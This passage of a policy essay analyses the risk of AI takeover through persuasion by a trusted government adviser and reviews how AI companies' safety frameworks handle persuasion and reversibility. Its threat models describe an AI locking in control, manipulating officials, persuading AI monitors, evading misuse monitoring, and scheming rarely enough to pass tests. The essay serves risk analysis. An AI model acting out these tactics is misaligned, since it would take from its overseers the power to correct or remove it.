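Even if people wanted to dismiss the adviser, their right to do so might have become useless. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which is held by whoever controls information and initiative. A minister may be free to reject every recommendation, but if the adviser also writes the list of alternatives, the minister can only replace one of the adviser's options with another.

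*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that a review of an AI system must be able to reach someone who can change how the system is used. An expert panel that publishes excellent criticism doesn't count if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. The review doesn't have to end in the system's removal. A government could keep the system and still have a real option to correct its decision, if it gave its reasons and could reconsider. The paper also acknowledges that keeping alternatives available has costs, which for an AI adviser might include paying for a rival supplier and for staff whose work the adviser could do more cheaply.

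Those staff may be the easiest part of the option to lose by accident. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human skill and the share of tasks people delegate to AI. In the model, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have and the share of tasks they still do. When skill has almost disappeared, even removing the AI does little to restore it, because people have too little left to build on.

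The paper calls this loss of skill irreversible, although in its equations skill can grow back from any amount above zero. In practice, the difference between slow recovery and no recovery may not matter much. If skill without the AI follows an S-shaped curve that begins with growth of about 50% a year, a civil service that had kept half its skill would need about three years to get back to 80%. One that had kept 1% would need about twelve. An AI adviser with a two-year head start on locking in its control might not leave time for either recovery. Delegation is normal and usually harmless, but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says, it becomes an existential concern when people permanently lose the means of revising it.

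### Preventing a takeover or preparing to undo one

Officials with a fixed budget have to divide it between making takeovers less likely and making them easier to undo. The expected-loss formula gives the value of each. The table uses the original illustrative figures: a 4% chance of a takeover by persuasion, a 1% chance of a takeover by weapons, and a loss of 0.05L from a takeover that people undo.

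| | Persuasion-led takeover | Weapons-led takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery probability (R) | 60% | 5% |
| Value of lowering P by one percentage point | 0.0043L | about 0.0095L |
| Value of raising R by one percentage point | 0.00038L | 0.000095L |

An extra point of R is worth four times as much for persuasion as for weapons, entirely because persuasion is four times as likely.

Reversibility matters because it affects how much a given effort raises R. Suppose that better monitoring raises the chance that enough people notice, in the four-step model, from 50% to 60%. If the chance of adequate means is 90% and the other steps are as in the earlier example, this adds about 3.2 percentage points to R and is worth 0.0012L. If the chance of adequate means is only 10%, the same monitoring adds about a third of a point and is worth 0.00013L. Access to the data centres makes a takeover less bad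 on average and makes an early warning about nine times as valuable, because people can act on the warning.

So a more reversible disaster doesn't necessarily deserve less preparation. Hospitals spend a lot on treating heart attacks partly because treatment often works, and they would have less reason to buy ambulances for a disease that nobody could treat.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) provides a way to compare the two kinds of spending. It treats the chance of extinction from a given cause as the product of three chances: that prevention fails, that the response fails, and that humanity then cannot survive. Halving any of them halves the total, so money should go wherever halving is cheapest. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg add that a chance close to 100% is often very hard to halve.

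Halving the chance that people fail to recover from a takeover reduces the number of permanent takeovers as much as halving P does. After a weapons-led takeover with R at 5%, this would mean raising R to 52.5%, which looks close to hopeless against an AI that commands an army. After a takeover by persuasion with R at 60%, it would mean raising R to 80%. Halving P is still slightly better, because it also prevents takeovers that people would have undone. For persuasion, halving P saves 0.0086L, and halving the chance of failure saves 0.0076L.

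Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three defences if the budget is large, because the cheapest improvements in each run out. A small budget may be better spent on just one. They don't divide money between different risks, so their argument supports preparing to recover from a takeover won by persuasion, but it doesn't show how much money to take from work on weapons.

### The case for preventing irreversible harms first

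Many people would still put irreversible harms first. They could argue that extermination allows no second attempt, while money spent too late on persuasion might still do some good. This argument is strong where the routes differ in reversibility, but it weakens as R for persuasion falls. At the 16% in the four-step example, preventing a takeover by persuasion is worth about 0.85L, not far below the 0.95L for weapons, and persuasion is also assumed to be more likely.

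A more serious objection to spending on recovery is that it may not work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the points at which people might intervene after a superintelligence exists, such as when it still depends on human resources, when it seeks access to weapons of mass destruction, or when someone tries to shut it down. The paper finds them unpromising because people who rely on them underestimate what such a system could do, including manipulating economic and technical systems or hacking its way to what it needed. If this is right, an extra point of R might be extremely expensive, and nearly all the money should go to earlier intervention.

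If R is 60%, preventing a tenth of persuasion-led takeovers is worth as much as raising R by about 4.5 points, so preparing for recovery is the better use of money only if it can raise R by that much for less than the prevention would cost. If R is 16%, the equivalent increase is about 8.9 points. Preventing a tenth of weapons-led takeovers is worth as much as raising R for persuasion by about 2.5 points. Nobody seems to know what any of these improvements would cost, and their costs could easily differ by larger factors than their values do. Spending on recovery would probably be worse than spending on prevention if the AI were a superintelligent adviser, but it looks much more worthwhile against an AI like Agent-5 in AI 2027, which was assumed to need only a lobbyist's political skill.

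The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because some measures can help both to prevent a takeover and to correct one. Evaluators who don't depend on the adviser might stop it from gaining decisive power, or be the first to notice that it had. A second adviser from an independent developer could contradict bad advice before a takeover and replace the first adviser afterwards.

### Why an expiring option favours acting early

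Option value can be a reason to act now as well as a reason to wait. The OECD illustrates this with climate change, where governments may be unable to recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to restore the climate if they wait. The same problem arises with an adviser. Waiting to grant it irrevocable authority keeps the option of correction open, but that option expires if people put off preparing for its removal.

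Preparation to correct a takeover could lose most of its value if it is delayed. In the example where the correction rate starts at 0.2 a year and halves every two years, and lock-in takes 20 years on average, R is 39%. Suppose preparation doubles the correction rate. If everything is ready on the day of the takeover, R rises to 62%. If it is ready four years later, R rises to only about 45%, because many of the chances for correction have passed. At 0.00038L per percentage point, early preparation is worth about 0.0087L and late preparation about 0.0021L. But people must pay for early preparation even though, in this example, there is a 96% chance that no such takeover will happen. They could save that money by waiting, but only if they would still be free to spend it against the adviser's wishes.

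Acting early also risks preparing for the wrong thing. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help, and he thinks specific research done too soon could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. He still favors doing some work early, because a change of direction brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner, lasting skills and institutions have more time to be useful, and some projects have many stages that must be done in order.

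When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he had reason to expect decades in which to learn. In experiments since then, AI systems have out-argued champion debaters, and planners now know much more about what they are preparing for. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a mix of work that covers a wide range of dates.

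*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in deciding when to pause AI development. The value of a short pause depends on how much researchers learn from it and how much danger remains for that knowledge to reduce. Researchers may learn more from a later pause, but by then some of the danger has already passed or done its harm.

With an AI adviser, this suggests starting with measures that could take years and would be useful against many different systems, such as training civil servants who can govern without AI, giving a court the right to suspend the adviser, and finding a second supplier. A test for one model's particular tricks can wait until the model exists. The adviser would have most reason to oppose the slower measures, and officials who had come to trust it might agree that they were a waste of money.

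## How AI companies and regulators have used reversibility to rank persuasion

Before releasing a model, AI companies have to decide which dangers to prepare for. The largest developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and what they will do if a model proves too capable. These frameworks have also served as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Meta and OpenAI track a danger only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it adopted that condition, but it did not say that the condition was the reason.

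### OpenAI's 2023 scale for persuasion

The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace, because a model can produce persuasive material at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI set the level there |
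|---|---|---|
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed or a talk with a typical person | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states |

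OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards kept its risk in every category at medium or below, and would continue developing it only if they kept the risk at high or below. Persuasion alone could therefore block a release. OpenAI called the levels speculative. It chose the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and did not require the harm to be irreversible.

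AI systems that out-argue champion debaters in text conversations seem to be above medium on this scale. Whether they reach high is less clear, because nobody has measured how much a national political leader would change the same people's views in a 14-minute chat.

### The five criteria of 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A tracked capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm at once, or if the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A sudden harm that people can repair therefore meets this last criterion, but a slow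 one doesn't.

OpenAI says that its framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which of the five criteria they fail. Its definition of severe harm requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, so OpenAI may have excluded persuasion for not being severe enough. One could also argue that persuasion fails any of the other four criteria.

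| Criterion | Why persuasion might fail it | Why persuasion might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AI persuasion has not yet caused harm on this scale | A persuaded official could start a war |
| Measurable | Effects on a whole society build up over months | Experiments can measure changes in opinions and actions |
| Severe | Loss of self-government has no death toll or price | Deaths and economic damage could follow |
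| Net new | Propaganda and lobbying are old | Cheap personal conversations with millions of people are not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Opinions change gradually and often drift back | An AI could use temporary support to make its power permanent |

The definition of severe harm fits a persuasion-led takeover badly because the result depends on when an analyst assesses the harm. In AI 2027, humans probably lose their last chance of control during an economic boom. An analyst would find no severe harm at that point, but might find the worst harm possible once the AI no longer needed people.

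Failing the criteria can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI created a second list at the same time, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. This list includes nuclear threats and autonomous replication, but not persuasion. OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion had too little potential for such harm or that other policies dealt with it well enough. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), supports the second explanation. OpenAI planned to rely on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where digital content came from.

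OpenAI applied the same test more leniently to AI self-improvement. It tracks that capability partly because rapid acceleration in AI progress is "potentially irremediable" and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Faster research harms nobody by itself, so the danger comes from what it makes possible later. Persuasion could be dangerous in the same way if an AI adviser used it to gain a position from which nobody could remove it.

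The framework still covers some forms of persuasion. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and another category covers models that deceive their overseers.

### Where the reversibility test came from

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. Meta (2025) had published that framework in February, and it covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the EA Forum. The current version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria that resemble OpenAI's but omits "measurable". Meta adds that harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy are still serious, and that other parts of the company deal with them.

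The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that some risks deserve special governance partly because their effects could be instantaneous or "potentially irreversible once triggered".

Reversibility is a sensible test for deciding what a company must do before release. Withdrawing a model won't stop a pandemic it helped someone start, but if it helped someone write misleading leaflets, the company can close the account and others can answer the leaflets. A company could therefore leave persuasion out of its framework while still considering it very dangerous. The test ranks persuasion below other risks if the teams that handle the excluded risks have less money or less power to stop a release. OpenAI's 2023 rules could block a model because of its persuasive ability, but version 2 has no equivalent.

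Meta covers persuasion when the harm is financial. Its catastrophic outcomes include large-scale fraud in which AI chooses victims, wins their trust and moves the money. A chatbot that persuaded a million people to vote a particular way would not be in scope unless it also led to what Meta calls loss of control.

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that power. Reversibility is part of this definition, and a permanent takeover by a trusted AI adviser seems to meet it. But Meta's scenarios cover development that outpaces testing, models that behave differently in tests, and models that disable or evade monitors, not a model that convinces the people in charge to leave it alone.

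### The dispute over OpenAI's decision

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, writes that the only technical explanation he could find for dropping persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that there is good reason to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But he objects that persuaded people may not want to undo what has happened, and he expects this problem to begin well below the old critical level. He adds that a model at the critical level could persuade its testers, and perhaps other AIs, that it wasn't at that level. He thinks OpenAI is worried about "mundane and reversible" persuasion, and that the threat won't stay that way.

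Mowshowitz's objection to the criterion is strong, but his inference about OpenAI's reason is less certain, because OpenAI's sentence refers to its definition of severe harm. If severity was the reason, restoring persuasion to the framework would take more than proof that it can be irreversible. OpenAI would also have to count a lasting loss of self-government as severe harm, even if nobody died and the economy grew.

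Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the removal "seems right". He remains somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but not so worried about the changes in people's views that OpenAI had focused on. He draws this distinction in a footnote without arguing for it, but it is useful because a test of how far an AI can change the average reader's views shows little about whether it could get one engineer to ignore a security alert. Someone could reasonably support dropping the 2023 scale and still want a threshold for manipulating people in important positions.

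Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report a similar split among experts. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He argued that the risk is vaguer than the risk of a model helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, and difficult to evaluate before release.

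He has a point, because a persuasive model's effect depends on who uses it, how often, and what else they hear. But being hard to measure is a weaker reason now than in April 2025. Researchers have since measured how AI changes opinions, petition signatures and donations, in some cases checking again months later. These experiments don't directly measure what a model could do to a country, but tests of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon are indirect too.

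### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the threshold as exploratory. Before releasing a model that has reached it, the company would need a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

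Google DeepMind considers how quickly manipulation does harm only when deciding how strongly to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It argues that harms from manipulation develop more slowly and that society can defend itself, so security measures that would greatly slow innovation are not justified. Despite the slower harm, it recommends security level 2 for manipulation, the same level as for weapons and cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, partly because their theft could have "long-lasting consequences".

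This use of reversibility is easier to defend than a rule that excludes a risk entirely. The company still tests for manipulation, and it can tighten its threshold if it is wrong to assume that harm would be slow. But the framework gives no evidence that social defences would work, and they could be much weaker in a country where most people got their information through the AI.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raised the company's recommendation to "level 2+" for all three kinds of misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also introduced lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks earlier, but only for weapons, AI research and misalignment. It is the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

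A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company's new tests of manipulation include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the method described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to an AI with explicit or non-explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. They examine both a model's propensity to manipulate and its success. Propensity is especially relevant to takeover because a misaligned AI might manipulate people without being asked. Neither measure shows whether people could later free themselves from the AI's influence.

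### The EU Code and OpenAI's second framework

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The same four appear in a company framework that the evaluation organisation METR (2025) keeps on its website. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. A company that signs the final version can't leave manipulation out merely because the harm looks slow or reversible.

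OpenAI has therefore listed manipulation again in a separate document, its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the Code and as the company's framework under California's AI law. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous models for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation.

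OpenAI says it treats manipulation differently because the risk area is too new for a settled approach and because it thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing models beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing a method for manipulation. The Code has therefore made OpenAI address manipulation, but has not made it treat manipulation like the other risks.

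The original Preparedness Framework continues alongside the new document. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Cyber capability is a tracked category, and version 2 of the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. An equally alarming result about persuasion would not trigger any such rule, because persuasion no longer has a critical level.

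### When monitoring after release is enough

Suppose a political group runs thousands of chatbot accounts that pose as voters. The developer notices the pattern, closes the accounts and warns election officials. Most of the effect on people's opinions fades once the chatbots stop talking to them. Monitoring could work better here than testing before release, which can't reveal which groups will use the model or what they will say with it.

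OpenAI's 2025 framework describes the principle that if a model helps with a harmful task, monitors must stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. This works only if the harm grows slowly enough, the developer can see it, and someone is willing and able to intervene. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument about biological, chemical and cyber misuse, which he expects to happen and be noticed on a small scale before it happens on a large one. He adds that a developer can withdraw a model that people reach only through its own service, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

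In the formula for the race between correction and lock-in, the outcome depends heavily on the speed of discovery. Suppose that a hostile campaign would need two years on average to gain permanent power, and that monitors find such campaigns after one month on average. The yearly rates are then 0.5 for lock-in and 12 for discovery, so discovery comes first 96% of the time. If an AI adviser hides its aims well enough that the same monitoring programme takes five years on average to discover them, discovery comes first only 29% of the time.

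These percentages also rest on the assumption that discovery leads straight to correction. Closing accounts won't remove a government the campaign has already helped elect, and a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model that people love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Monitoring gives people a chance to use whatever means of correction remain. A company that relies on it instead of testing is therefore betting that R, the recovery probability, will still be high when the warning comes. It could reduce the risk by deciding in advance which findings would make it withdraw the model and by giving outsiders access to the evidence.

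A trusted AI adviser would be especially hard to catch with monitoring designed for misuse. Such monitoring looks for suspicious users, but the adviser's users would be honest officials with ordinary questions. The manipulation would be in the answers, spread across thousands of conversations that might each look harmless. If the monitor were another AI, the adviser might also persuade it, as Mowshowitz suggests.

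### Misuse by people and takeover by an AI

Most of the rules on persuasion concern people who use AI to manipulate others. Companies deal with misaligned AI under different headings.

| Framework | Persuasion misused by people | AI that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Left to other policies | Safeguards against misaligned models |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Listed without tiers | Three tiers, based on autonomy, deception and unauthorised action |
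| Meta | Covered as a means of fraud | Scenarios about failures of testing and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | An exploratory threshold | A threshold for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No threshold | A threshold for sabotage by systems that people rely on |

A takeover by persuasion could fit neither the misuse category nor the loss-of-control category. A company looking for misuse expects a human culprit, and there wouldn't be one. A company looking for loss of control mostly expects hidden code, disabled monitors or stolen resources, while an AI adviser might need only a series of meetings with ministers.

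The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 comes closest to covering a takeover by persuasion. It has no threshold for persuasion, though Anthropic says it uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond the policy. One threshold does cover AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and of subterfuge. The concern is that such systems could carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people see about their safety. It might later apply to AI systems in government.

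This threshold avoids the problem with OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it doesn't require any immediate deaths or economic damage. An adviser that made a later catastrophe much more likely could cross the threshold while everyone was prosperous. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe has the same advantage, since it depends on the loss of expected value.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. That is reasonable for a flaw hidden in code, which engineers can usually fix once they find it, but less so for persuasion, because noticing is only the first of the four steps of correction. A safety case for an AI adviser in government would also have to cover the other three.

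OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap. It gives examples of claims a developer could make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but an AI adviser might not need to, because officials would carry out its recommendations. Another is that the model has no access to the "output channels" through which it could do harm. A developer might be able to block a hacking agent's channels by cutting off its internet access, but an adviser has to be able to talk to people to be useful.

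OpenAI would also accept evidence that the model is aligned, or that human and AI overseers can reliably detect and prevent harm. Stein-Perlman doubts that testing a model's behaviour can provide strong evidence of alignment, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during the tests. He also notes that the framework's only clear trigger for these safeguards is high cyber capability. This may matter less than it seems, because a model capable enough to run a government is likely to be very good at hacking too. Its hacking ability would then trigger the safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI might never have tested how well it could win over its human overseers.
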